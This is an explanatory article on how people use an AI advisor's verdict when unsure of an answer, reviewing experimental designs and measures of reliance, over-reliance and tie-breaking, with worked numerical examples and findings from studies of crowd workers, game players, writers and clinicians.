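# How people use an AI advisor's verdict when they are unsure of the answer

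## How studies of AI advice are set up

AI systems now advise doctors who screen for breast cancer, bank staff who decide on loans and crowd workers who check facts. The system supplies an answer, and a person makes the final decision. Psychologists and computer scientists study how people use that answer and whether they are right more often with it than they would be alone. Much of this research is relevant to people who are unsure, because someone who already knows the answer has little need for advice.

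In a study of AI advice, a rater might have to judge whether a sentence from a chatbot's reply is accurate. The reply explains that some lakes are green because of algae that feed on phosphorus and nitrogen, and the rater's sentence is "These elements act as fertilizers for algae." She can label it accurate, inaccurate, unsupported or disputed, or choose "Can't confidently assess". She searches the web for a few minutes and finds pages that call phosphorus a nutrient but none that calls it a fertilizer, so "accurate" and "unsupported" seem to her about equally likely. A blue box above the sentence shows an AI system's fact-check, with the label "Accurate" and a note that this prediction could be incorrect. She chooses "accurate" and goes on to the next sentence.

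In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) gave the fictional rater's task to real crowd workers. They used 1,918 sentences from the replies of Google's chatbot Gemini, and the sentence about algae is their own example of this material.

The label "Accurate" in the blue box is the AI's verdict, its stated answer on this one case. The box can hold other things too. Some of Jain and colleagues' raters saw search results and quotations from web pages, or a short argument about each claim in the sentence, or a percentage for the system's confidence. None of that is part of the verdict. Reliance is what the rater does: she relies on the AI if its output changes her answer or decides it. Tie-breaking is narrower. She lets the verdict decide because her own judgment has left two or more answers about equally likely. Had she been convinced that the sentence was unsupported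 and given way all the same, she would have relied on the AI without breaking any tie. Had she been sure that it was accurate before she looked at the box, her answer would match the verdict and the AI would have had no part in it. (A clinic that uses an AI to settle a disagreement between two human readers of the same scan follows a different practice, in which neither reader need be in doubt.)

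Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, follow Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, in defining trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is behaviour, so an observer can see it. Trust and reliance often occur together, but either can occur without the other. A client may distrust her bank's adviser and still follow his recommendation because she thinks it is her best option, or she may trust him in general and reject this recommendation. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) makes the same distinction, between a willingness to accept vulnerability and acting on the advice. People also rely on a system for reasons unrelated to trust, such as saving time, as Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to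 Build Human-Compatible AI*. A questionnaire about trust is therefore a poor substitute for observing what people do.

### The older worry about automation

Research in the 1990s was about autopilots, alarms and process controllers. In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley named two opposite failures. Misuse is relying too much on automation, which can lead people to monitor it badly or can bias their decisions. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped. Parasuraman and Riley traced disuse largely to false alarms, which often happen because whoever set the threshold did not consider how rare the dangerous event was.

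Lee and See give one example of people relying too much on automation and one of people relying too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost part of the benefit. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001), written for the US Army Research Laboratory, also starts from the observation that operators do both.

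One explanation of misuse is automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated cue instead of looking at other information. In a 1999 study, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick separated errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the system did not flag it, from errors of commission, in which people follow a wrong recommendation although other evidence contradicts it. Ibrahim and colleagues note that researchers often describe over-reliance as an error of commission. But automation bias is a hypothesis about how a person thinks, whereas over-reliance can be counted, and the difference matters for tie-breaking. The rater with the algae sentence searched first and used the verdict where her own evidence ran out. Another rater might read the verdict, never search, and also submit "accurate", and nobody could tell the two raters apart from the label alone.

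Lee and See wanted designers to aim for trust that matches what the system can do. To tell whether people's behaviour shows this match, researchers need to know what those people would have answered without the system. They have two main ways to find this out.

### Answer, advice, second answer

The more direct design comes from research on human advice, where psychologists call it the judge-advisor system, the "judge" being the person who makes the decision. *Advice taking and decision-making* (Bonaccio and Dalal, 2006) is the standard review of the early work, and *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* (Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, 2023) continues from there, covering 143 studies from 2006 to 2020. In the typical laboratory study that Kämmer and colleagues describe, a participant gives an opinion, sees the opinion of an anonymous adviser, and then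 revises her own, all within minutes. She usually has no say in whether she gets advice, and she can gain at most a small payment for accuracy.

Studies often ask for a number, such as the distance between two cities. A participant who first says 300 kilometres and is then advised 500 can move to 400, and the size of the move shows how much weight she gave the advice. When the answer is a label, someone who has said "accurate" and then sees "inaccurate" can only keep her answer or switch, so a smaller effect of the advice shows only in how sure she feels.

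Schemmer and colleagues applied the design to AI advice. They insist on a first answer, given before the person sees the AI's verdict, because only that answer can show whether the AI caused a mistake. If the verdict is wrong and her final answer is wrong in the same way, she may have abandoned the right answer because of the AI, or she may have been about to get it wrong anyway. A doctor who would have found a cancer but missed it because of the AI is in a very different ethical position from one who would have missed it unaided.

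The person's first answer, the AI's verdict and the person's final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. Schemmer and colleagues leave out the four in which the AI confirms the person's first answer, because there is no way to tell whether someone who never had to choose was relying on the AI or on herself. On a yes/no question, exactly one of them is right when they disagree, so the other four combinations fit in a two-by-two table showing whether the AI was right and whether the person switched.

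| | Person switches to the AI's verdict | Person stays with her first answer |
|---|---|---|
| **AI right** (first answer wrong) | Correct AI reliance: final answer right | Incorrect self-reliance: final answer wrong (under-reliance) |
| **AI wrong** (first answer right) | Incorrect AI reliance: final answer wrong (over-reliance) | Correct self-reliance: final answer right |

The names of the four outcomes come from Schemmer and colleagues. Appropriate reliance means that decisions fall in the top left and bottom right cells as often as the available information allows. The table needs more cells when a question has more than two possible answers, because the person and the AI can then disagree and both be wrong.

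Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 100 yes/no questions and the AI is right on 60. If the person always switches to the AI's answer, she gets 60 right, and her 40 errors are all over-reliance. If she never switches, she gets 40 right, and her 60 errors are all under-reliance. If she tosses a coin each time, she can expect about 50 right, with about 20 errors of over-reliance and 30 of under-reliance. Switching more often reduces under-reliance but increases over-reliance. To get more than 60 right, she must be able to tell, at least some of the time, which of the AI's verdicts are wrong. Schemmer and colleagues make the general point that when a person cannot detect any pattern in the AI's errors, she does best to always follow the AI if it is better than she is on average, and never follow it if it is worse.

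Some studies define over-reliance more loosely than the table does. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance. In about ten of them, over-reliance meant any final answer that repeated a wrong verdict, whatever the person had thought before. About ten others used the outcomes in the table. The table's stricter definition is more useful here because it limits "over-reliance" to people who would have done better alone.

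Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to grading reliance by outcomes. The person deciding doesn't know which row of the table she is in. She can only judge how likely she and the AI each are to be right. Someone who follows a wrong verdict when her own chances were about as good as the AI's is in the same cell as someone who does so when her own chances were much better, though only the second choice was very foolish. Guo and colleagues would instead compare how often people side with the AI after disagreeing with it to how often a rational decision-maker with the same information would. The objection is especially strong for tie-breaking, where a person gives up a first answer that was close to a guess. Her choice can be sensible when she makes it and still count as over-reliance in the table.

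The judge-advisor design makes people commit to an answer even when they have none. On a yes/no question, a pure guess will match the AI's verdict about half the time. Those cases are counted as confirmations and left out of the table, although the person would have followed the AI in them too. So the design detects perhaps half of the cases in which people use the AI's verdict to break a tie. Answering first may also change the behaviour under study. Jain and colleagues mention it as one way designers make people think before they see advice.

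### A verdict on the screen from the start

In the other design, any AI verdict is visible from the start. This resembles ordinary use, in which people seldom write down their own answer before looking at the AI's. Each person answers only once, so researchers can't compare a person's answers before and after seeing the verdict. They instead have a separate group do the same task without help, and infer reliance from the difference between the groups.

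Jain and colleagues used this design in their main comparison, splitting crowd workers into ten separate groups that averaged 72 people each. One group rated sentences unassisted, and the other nine saw different selections from the AI's output. To measure over-reliance, the researchers checked whether assisted raters made more errors than unassisted raters on sentences the AI got wrong. In an invented example, the unassisted group gets 30 out of 100 ratings of such sentences wrong, and the assisted group gets 45 wrong. The 15 extra errors indicate over-reliance. People would probably have made the other 30 anyway, but a simple count of agreements with the wrong verdict would include them.

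The inference has limits that the judge-advisor design does not share. The 15 is a net figure. For example, the AI's output may have misled 20 raters and led 5 others to the right answer by prompting them to look harder. Nor can anyone tell which errors the AI caused. Jain and colleagues' measure of under-reliance is even less precise, because it counts every wrong answer on a sentence that the AI got right, without subtracting the unassisted group's errors. It therefore includes both raters who considered the verdict and rejected it and raters who never looked at it.

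The comparison also depends on the groups being alike. Jain and colleagues already had data from an earlier unassisted group, but they ran a new one for this comparison because raters' performance can vary with the time of day or week and can improve with practice. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, also compare assisted with unassisted raters, separately for questions the AI got right and questions it got wrong. They warn that their comparisons are observational and do not show what the assistance caused.

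In 20 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review, participants gave an answer before seeing the advice. In four, they saw the advice from the start, and some papers used both designs. These counts probably overstate how common it is to ask for an answer first, because the review included only studies with objective measures of appropriate reliance, and several of those measures require a first answer. Twenty of the 22 experiments used novices. In seven, the "AI" was simulated, and the experimenters had made up its advice or arranged it in advance.

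To study tie-breaking, researchers also have to record how unsure people were, and the order of events affects this measurement too. In the judge-advisor design, they can ask for a confidence rating along with the first answer, before the advice can affect it. When the verdict is on the screen from the start, people report their confidence after seeing it, and a rater who was torn at first may by then feel fairly sure. Jain and colleagues asked raters how confident they were, on a four-point scale, but did not use the ratings in their analysis. They also asked raters to avoid "Can't confidently assess" and scored it as a wrong answer. This put some pressure on raters who were stuck to choose a label, and in several of the groups one was already on the screen.

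## What agreement rates show and what they miss

The agreement rate, the simplest measure of reliance, is the share of cases in which a person's final answer matches the AI's verdict. Researchers can compute it without knowing the correct answer or what the person answered before seeing the verdict, so it is available almost anywhere, even from the ordinary records of a bank or a hospital. But it is easy to misread, because a person and an AI that are both good at a task will often agree even if the person never looks at the verdict.

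Suppose an AI gives verdicts on 100 yes/no questions and is right on 80. A person answers each question before she sees the verdict, and then answers again. Her answers fall out like this:

| | AI right (80 questions) | AI wrong (20 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| First answer matches the verdict | 55 | 10 |
| First answer differs, and she switches | 10 | 4 |
| First answer differs, and she keeps it | 15 | 6 |

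Her final answers match the verdict 79 times, but that count overstates how much she relies on the AI, because 65 of those answers already matched before she saw any advice. She switched to the AI's answer in the other 14. The switch rate counts only the 35 cases where she and the AI first disagreed, and hers is 40%.

Neither rate depends on whether the advice was any good. Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures that do. Relative AI reliance is the share of correct advice that a person adopts after a wrong first answer, and relative self-reliance is the share of wrong advice that she rejects after a correct one.

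| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | final answers equal to the verdict ÷ all answers | 79 ÷ 100 = 79% |
| Switch rate | switches to the verdict ÷ initial disagreements | 14 ÷ 35 = 40% |
| Right advice adopted | switches to a right verdict ÷ cases with a wrong first answer and a right verdict | 10 ÷ 25 = 40% |
| Wrong advice resisted | right first answers kept ÷ cases with a right first answer and a wrong verdict | 6 ÷ 10 = 60% |

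Schemmer and colleagues' two shares need to be read together, since someone who always switches adopts 100% of the right advice and resists none of the wrong. The woman in the example switches in 40% of disagreements when the AI is right and in 40% when it is wrong, which is no better than chance. When a person switches equally often for right and wrong advice, the two shares add up to 100%. A higher sum means that the person can tell right advice from wrong to some extent.

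Her accuracy still rises from 65% to 71%, because the AI happens to be right in most of the disagreements. If she had always followed it, she would have reached 80%.

When the answer is a number, researchers use the weight of advice instead:

weight of advice = |final answer − first answer| ÷ |advice − first answer|

A move from 300 kilometres to 400 on advice of 500 gives a weight of 0.5. (In the appendix to Raees and Papangelis's review the fraction is upside down, which would give 2.)

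*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik, Vössing and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers often confuse how much people rely on an AI with how good their decisions are. In the example, the woman's agreement rate would be 79% and her switch rate 40% however her 14 switches turned out. She would have ended with 79 right answers if all 14 had been to right verdicts, but with 59 if she had given up all 10 of her right answers and adopted only 4 right verdicts.

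### Two readings of the same numbers

Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures on 199 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI was right on 86% of reviews overall, but the researchers chose each participant's 16 reviews so that it was wrong on half. People who saw only the AI's verdict adopted about 30% of the right advice and resisted about 72% of the wrong advice. Schemmer and colleagues took the 72% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice.

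That reading is hard to accept. Participants resisted wrong advice 72% of the time, so they gave way to it 28% of the time, almost exactly as often as they gave way to right advice (29%). They seem to have been reluctant to switch at all, and their accuracy slipped slightly after the advice, from 55.5% to 53.9%.

A second group also saw which words had influenced the AI. They adopted 39% of the right advice and resisted 69% of the wrong advice. Schemmer and colleagues argue that the explanations did more than make people follow the AI, because resistance to wrong advice did not fall significantly. But resistance may still have fallen by an amount too small to detect. It is safer to test directly whether explanations change people's response to right advice more than their response to wrong advice.

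*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports such a test. Explanations raised the score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but their effect on how often people followed the AI did not differ detectably between right and wrong verdicts. A score like this can rise simply because people follow the AI more, provided the AI is right in most of the disagreements. If the woman in the example raised her switch rate from 40% to 60% for right and wrong verdicts alike, she would get 74 answers right instead of 71 without getting better at spotting bad verdicts.

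In larger data sets, people show some ability to tell right advice from wrong. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten such data sets, with tasks that ranged from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfakes. When people disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 34% of the time if it was right, and 20% of the time if it was wrong and their own answer was right.

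### Why agreement at the start is uninformative

In the example, 65 of the 100 questions provide no evidence about reliance, because the woman's first answer already matched the verdict. The weight of advice can't measure reliance in such cases either, because its formula divides by zero when the advice equals the first answer.

Even in those cases, the advice may have made the person surer or stopped her from checking further. Earlier advice may also have shaped her first answer. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), von Felten, Schöning and colleagues asked 46 people to decide whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever, each time before and after seeing an AI's suggestion. They noted that repeated contact with the AI could influence the answers people gave *before* the next piece of advice, so they included each trial's position in their analysis. A first answer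 late in an experiment may therefore differ from what the person would have said if she had never used the AI.

The agreement rate is especially misleading for people who are unsure of the answer. Suppose someone has no idea about 40 yes/no questions, and the AI is right on 32 of them. She guesses each answer, looks at the verdict and always adopts it. About 20 of her guesses match the verdict anyway. In the other 20 cases, she can expect to exchange 16 wrong answers for right ones and 4 right answers for wrong ones. Her expected accuracy therefore rises from 50% to 80%, even though her 100% agreement rate could be mistaken for blind over-reliance. Always adopting the verdict would lower her expected accuracy only if the AI were right on less than half of these questions, and the agreement rate doesn't show how often the AI is right.

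Agreement can be lower where reliance is greater. Suppose a person's first answers match the AI's verdict on 90% of the questions she feels sure about, and she never switches on the other 10%. On the questions where she is guessing, her first answers match 50% of the time, and she switches to the AI's answer in half of the remaining cases. Her agreement rate is then 90% when she is sure and 75% when she is unsure, although she switched only when she was unsure.

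### What counts as over-reliance

*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) presents the loose definition of over-reliance, which counts every wrong verdict a person accepts, as the traditional view. By this definition, the woman in the 100-question example over-relies on 14 of the 20 wrong verdicts, or 70%. She had 10 of those 14 questions wrong before she saw the AI's verdict.

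Schemmer and colleagues would count only the right answers that the woman gave up, which is 4 out of 10, or 40%. A formula listed at the end of Raees and Papangelis's review divides the same 4 cases by all 35 disagreements, which gives 11%. Jain and colleagues' comparison with unassisted accuracy gives a fall of 20 percentage points, because on the 20 questions that the AI gets wrong, she is right 10 times alone and 6 times with advice.

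The same behaviour can be reported as 70%, 40%, 20 percentage points or 11%, depending on how a study defines its measure. A reader who compares the headline figures of two studies without checking the definitions could easily conclude that one group is far more gullible than the other, even though both behaved identically.

Some definitions of reliance differ in kind. A "dominance" view, which Raees and Papangelis trace to Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023), is about how strongly the technology sways the final decision, and it uses odds ratios instead of percentages. Its term for switching from a wrong answer to a right verdict is "beneficial over-reliance", which most other researchers would consider a contradiction. Ibrahim and colleagues sorted 1,339 reported AI incidents by whether people had relied on a system without adequate verification, supervision or critical evaluation.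 This standard concerns how people behave, so someone could fail it and still get the right answer.

Based on differences between Berger and colleagues' estimates, when the AI was wrong, people with advice were modestly less accurate than people without it, by about 5 percentage points. They were about 5 or 6 points more accurate when the AI was right, which was 77% of the time.

Sensible behaviour can cause a much larger fall. Working alone, the guesser with 40 questions is right on about half of the 8 that the AI gets wrong. When she follows the AI, she gets all 8 wrong, even though her overall accuracy rises by 30 points. She could avoid this fall only by knowing which 8 verdicts were wrong.

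### Following too often, or following on the wrong cases

Guo and colleagues built their framework to deal with this difficulty. Their rational decision-maker sees the question, the person's first answer and the AI's verdict. She knows how often each is right in cases of that kind, and she picks whichever answer has the higher expected payoff. The reliance level, written γ, is the probability of ending with the AI's answer when it differs from the person's own:

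γ = Pr(final answer = verdict | verdict ≠ first answer)

When the same person gives the first answer and makes the final decision, γ is the switch rate. The person over-relies on the AI if their γ is higher than the rational decision-maker's, and under-relies if it is lower. This definition compares overall rates, so a single decision can't count as over-reliance.

Guo and colleagues then ask how much a wrong γ costs. If the person and the AI are both just guessing, any switch rate is as good as any other, and it would be silly to criticise someone for choosing the wrong one. They therefore compare four scores:

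- R₀, the baseline, is the better of two fixed policies: always keeping one's own answer or always taking the AI's.
- R, the benchmark, is what the rational decision-maker scores when she chooses case by case.
- Rᵐ is what she would score if she had to switch exactly as often as the real person did, but could choose the cases.
- B is what the real person scored.

Reliance loss is the gap between R and Rᵐ, which comes from switching too often or too seldom. Discrimination loss is the gap between Rᵐ and B, which comes from switching on the wrong cases. Each loss is divided by R − R₀, the most that anyone could gain by combining the two sources of answers.

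In the 100-question example, B is 71 and R₀ is 80. R depends on how well the available information shows who is right when the woman and the AI disagree. If it shows this perfectly, the rational decision-maker misses only the 10 questions that both got wrong, so R is 90. A rational decision-maker limited to 14 switches would switch only to correct verdicts and score 79. The woman therefore lost 11 points by switching too seldom and 8 by switching on the wrong questions.

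Now suppose that nothing in the questions or answers distinguishes the good verdicts from the bad. The rational decision-maker can do no better than to follow the AI every time, so R is 80. With only 14 switches, spread blindly, she would expect to score 71, the same as the woman. All 9 lost points now come from switching too seldom. There is no discrimination loss, since there was nothing to discriminate by. (R − R₀ is zero here, so the losses have to stay in points.)

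Whether someone judged badly or only switched too seldom therefore depends on what she could have known, which is hard to estimate. In many experiments every case is a unique piece of text, so the data contain only one outcome per case, and a benchmark fitted to them in effect gives the rational decision-maker the answers in advance. Guo and colleagues treat this benchmark as an upper bound. For a lower bound, they group similar cases and let the rational decision-maker know only how each group tends to turn out. Their main analyses use the upper bound, and they report that the lower bound supports the same conclusions.

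Guo and colleagues reanalysed three published experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues (2021), people answered multiple-choice questions from the American law school entrance test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues agree that people took the AI's answer more often than was ideal, but find that this lowered their performance very little. Nearly all of the shortfall in performance came from taking the AI's answer on the wrong questions, so general warnings to trust the AI less would have helped these people little.

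In Lai and Tan's 2019 experiment on fake hotel reviews, by contrast, the AI was so much better than the participants that even a rational decision-maker gained hardly anything from the human answers. Guo and colleagues consider the design poorly suited to studying complementarity, where people and AI together do better than either alone. They also found that telling people how accurate the AI was led to less discrimination loss than showing them a heatmap of influential words, with about the same reliance loss.

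In the last of the three, by Fogliato and colleagues (2021), people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Some saw the AI's prediction from the start, and others gave their own answer before seeing it. Those who answered first had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss. Committing to an answer first seems to have brought people closer to the right amount of switching without helping them choose when to switch.

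Discrimination loss also has two possible causes, which Guo and colleagues acknowledge the framework cannot separate. A person may misjudge how likely the AI is to be right, or how likely she is to be right herself. These are different problems for someone in doubt, who may feel torn on a question she would usually get right, or feel sure about one where she does no better than chance.

Berger and colleagues make a similar split with signal detection theory, a method from research on perception. They treat switching to right advice as a hit and switching to wrong advice as a false alarm. With z as the function that turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, the two measures are

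d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

A higher d′ means that people are better at telling right advice from wrong, and a positive c means that they are generally reluctant to switch. The pooled rates of 34% and 20% give a d′ of about 0.4 and a c of about 0.6, so these people were weak at telling right advice from wrong and markedly reluctant to change their answers. The woman with 100 questions has a d′ of exactly 0. Unlike Guo and colleagues' losses, neither d′ nor c measures how many right answers were at stake.

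### What reviewers of the measures found

Researchers have not settled on any of these measures. In the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the most common was plain accuracy, used in 16. Thirteen measured over-reliance but only 8 measured under-reliance, so researchers have paid more attention to people who follow bad advice than to people who ignore good advice. About 8 reported agreement or switch rates, but these rates are more common than that count suggests, because Raees and Papangelis excluded studies that measured nothing else.

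Twenty of the 22 experiments also asked people for their impressions, such as how much they trusted the system or how useful they found it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's ratings of their reliance accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often they agreed with the AI's advice, and agreement is itself a flawed measure of reliance.

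Raees and Papangelis add that few studies relate their measures to task difficulty or follow people over time as they get to know a system. Ibrahim and colleagues, who looked at over-reliance on language models in 2025, raise a more basic problem. Earlier research mostly dealt with tasks that have clear standards of correctness, whereas a chatbot's reply can be partly right, or can concern a personal choice with no agreed answer. Every measure in this section that separates good reliance from bad requires knowing whether the verdict was right.

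### What a measure of tie-breaking needs

The figures for the 100-question example don't show whether the woman was using the AI to break ties. She may have been torn in 14 of the 35 disagreements and switched only in those 14. Or she may have switched in 40% of disagreements, whether she was torn or sure. Her agreement rate, her switch rate, both of Schemmer and colleagues' shares and her final accuracy would be the same either way.

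To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need her confidence rating from before she saw the verdict. They could then compare how often she switches when she is unsure with how often she switches when she is sure. They would also need to know how often the AI was right in each kind of case. If she was unsure and switched to the AI's answer 14 times, and it was right in 10 of them, she made a net gain of 6 right answers. She would have had a net loss of 6 if it had been right in only 4.

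A confidence rating taken before people see the AI's verdict also helps interpret cases where their first answer already matched it. If a person guesses "yes" and the verdict is also "yes", the first rating shows that she was guessing, and a second rating after the verdict shows whether the match reassured her. The first rating cannot show whether she would have changed her answer if the verdict had been "no".

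Some researchers have collected such ratings but lost the information in their analysis. Schemmer and colleagues asked for confidence on a seven-point scale before and after the advice. They expected the change to matter more than the starting level, and they added up the changes over all 16 reviews, which mixes cases where a person was torn with cases where she was sure. A 2022 deepfake study by Groh and colleagues, whose data Berger and colleagues reused, came even closer to recording ties. Participants moved a slider between certainty that a video was genuine and certainty that it was fake, with the midpoint meaning that both were equally likely. Berger and colleagues needed a yes/no answer from everyone, so they randomly assigned the people at the midpoint to "fake" or "genuine". Only 8 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review recorded people's confidence at all, so nobody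 can identify the ties in most of the others.

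## Whether people follow the AI more when they are unsure

When researchers compare people's switch rates at different levels of initial self-confidence, they could find any of three patterns.

Under *steady deference*, people switch to the AI's answer equally often however sure they were of their own. Someone might switch in 40% of disagreements because she is in a hurry or thinks the computer is usually right. Under *gradual weighting*, people switch more often as their confidence falls, without any sudden change. Under *tie-breaking proper*, people follow the AI when their confidence is below a certain threshold and otherwise keep their own answer.

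Takayanagi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, write the threshold rule as a formula, which they adapt from earlier work by Mahmood and colleagues. With c for self-confidence and τ for the threshold, it is

final answer = own answer if c ≥ τ, and the AI's verdict if c < τ

The name "tie-breaking" fits only if the threshold τ is low. With a high τ, the same formula describes someone who follows the AI unless she is almost certain.

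These invented switch rates show what each pattern would look like in the data:

| Self-confidence before the verdict | Steady deference | Gradual weighting | Tie-breaking proper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 40% | 70% | 100% |
| Leaning one way | 40% | 50% | 0% |
| Fairly sure | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| Certain | 40% | 10% | 0% |

Researchers can rule out steady deference by comparing only the top and bottom rows. To distinguish gradual weighting from tie-breaking, they also need the rows in between, and preferably many decisions by each person.

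### What people say they do

Stall Catchers is an online game in which volunteers watch clips of blood vessels in mouse brains and mark each vessel as flowing or stalled, to help research on Alzheimer's disease. In *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity*, Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) gave 58 of its players a version with a simulated AI assistant whose accuracy was fixed at 75%. After 20 practice clips, the players labelled 40 clips alone, then 40 with the AI's recommendation and the correct answer shown after each clip, and a last 40 with only the recommendation.

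Afterwards, the players described in their own words how they had used the recommendations. Nineteen said they consulted or followed the AI when they were unsure what they had seen, the most common answer. Ten said they used it to check their answers or as a reason to look again, six said they ignored it, and five said they mostly acted on its warnings of a stall.

Inkpen and colleagues also sorted the players by how well they had done alone. Their figures are shares of all clips, and the last two columns below convert them into shares of the AI's right verdicts and of its wrong verdicts.

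| Players | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with the AI | Agreed with right verdicts | Agreed with wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 novices | 51% | 67% | 77% | 64% |
| 33 middling players | 68% | 74% | 77% | 40% |
| 9 experts | 88% | 88% | 91% | 20% |

Fifteen novices improved and one stayed the same, though as a group they remained below the 75% they would have reached by always following the AI. Twenty of the middling players improved and 11 got worse. The experts' average performance did not change.

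Novices and experts agreed with the AI about equally often, in 74% and 73% of clips, but the novices relied on it much more. Working alone, a novice gets about 49% of clips wrong, so she would match about 49% of the wrong verdicts without any influence from the AI. The actual figure was 64%, or 15 points more. The same calculation gives about 8 extra points for the middling players and for the experts. For right verdicts, the extra agreement was 26 points among novices, 9 among middling players and 3 among experts. (This assumes that the clips the AI got wrong were no harder for people than the others.)

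So the less skilled players moved further towards the AI. But they may not have been less sure of their answers, since a novice can be confident and wrong. Inkpen and colleagues did not record a first answer or a confidence rating on the clips with AI help, so nobody can check whether the 19 players did what they said they did.

Following the AI when unsure had mixed results. The researchers randomly assigned players to three versions of the assistant, all 75% accurate. One was equally good with both kinds of vessel, one recognised 95% of flowing vessels but only 55% of stalled ones, and one did the reverse. On their own, the players recognised 75% of flowing vessels and 57% of stalled ones, so they most needed help with stalls. Eleven middling players said they followed the AI when unsure. Of the five who had the balanced assistant, four did worse than they had done alone. The two whose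 assistant was best at flowing vessels both improved, and the four whose assistant was best at stalls all ended above 75%. These groups are tiny, but the results suggest that following the AI when unsure helps most when the AI is good at the cases the person finds hardest.

Some people use an AI's score to break ties when writing in a foreign language. In *How Non-native English Speakers Use, Assess, and Select AI-Generated Paraphrases*, Kim, Le and colleagues (2024) watched 22 Korean students write English emails with a tool that offered four rewordings of any text they selected. The students could ask for translations, explanations, example sentences and word frequencies, or for an "AI Score" that graded each rewording as a percentage. Six of them used the score when they had examined the rewordings closely and still could not choose. One reasoned that "perhaps the one with the higher numerical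 value would be better." Four used word frequency in the same way. The click records fit these accounts, because the share of clicks on the score and word frequency rose towards the end of long decisions.

The students used the score to break ties even though they rated it the least trustworthy of the five aids, and ten complained that they could not see how it worked. Twelve students also liked it for a quick first look at the suggestions, and one of them considered only the highest-scoring one. In those cases, the score narrowed the choice before any tie arose.

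In *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, Partridge, Gillespie and colleagues (2025) interviewed 30 clinicians who look for melanoma, mostly in Australia and New Zealand. One dermatologist said they looked at the AI's output "quite often" when unsure or "vacillating". A melanographer, a technician who photographs and screens patients' skin, used it only when she was unsure. Highly experienced clinicians were rarely unsure.

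People who consult an AI when they are unsure do not always follow it. One dermatologist would cut out a lesion that still looked suspicious even if the AI called it benign, and would treat a colleague's opinion the same way. Primary care doctors who were unsure about a chest X-ray preferred to wait for the radiologist rather than rely on the AI. These doctors could do something other than choose between their own answer and the AI's. In most experiments, participants have to submit one of the answers on offer, which may make following the AI seem more natural than it is in a clinic.

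People also consult the AI when they are not in doubt. Several clinicians Partridge and colleagues interviewed looked at its output after making a decision they were confident in, because they liked to see it confirmed. *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions* (Collins, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gave 100 people multiple-choice questions and a button that revealed a language model's answer. Some later said they had pressed it out of curiosity or to double-check. Asking for the AI's verdict is therefore weak evidence that a person was unsure.

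People could also be flattering themselves a little in all these accounts. "I only used it when I couldn't decide" sounds more responsible than "I went along with it", and people may not notice how often the AI's verdict sways them when they feel sure.

### What people do

Research on behaviour began with industrial controls. Lee and Moray (1994), in *Trust, Self-Confidence, and Operators' Adaptation to Automation*, had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant by hand or with an automatic system. People generally used the automatic system when their trust in it exceeded their self-confidence, and took manual control when their self-confidence was higher. On this account, how unsure people must be before they use a system depends on how much they trust it. Someone who is equally unsure in two cases can follow a system she trusts and ignore one she distrusts.

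*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025) found a similar balance in people using a chatbot's advice. In the first study, 200 Americans each planned four events, such as a camping trip or an office retreat. Before planning each event, they rated their confidence in their own planning and in the AI's on a scale from 1 to 7. They could then ask for a plan that ChatGPT had written in advance, and use as much or as little of it as they liked.

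Participants asked for the AI's plan on 81% of the events. When their self-confidence was one standard deviation higher, the odds that they would ask were less than a fifth as high. When their confidence in the AI was one standard deviation higher, the odds were about five times as high. Self-confidence was much more weakly linked to how closely they copied the plan once they had it. A one standard deviation difference in self-confidence was associated with a difference of only 0.03 in textual similarity, on a scale from 0 to 1. Most people who saw the plan stayed close to it, since more than half of the plans written after asking for advice were over 80% similar to the AI's.

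Of the 200 participants, 126 asked for advice on all four events and 16 never asked. These 142 people may always have felt unsure enough to want help, or always sure enough to do without it. They might equally have had a fixed habit of asking or not asking, however sure they felt. For those who always asked, that habit would be steady deference. The advice was also about plans, such as one for a camping trip, rather than questions with a right answer, so these results bear only indirectly on tie-breaking.

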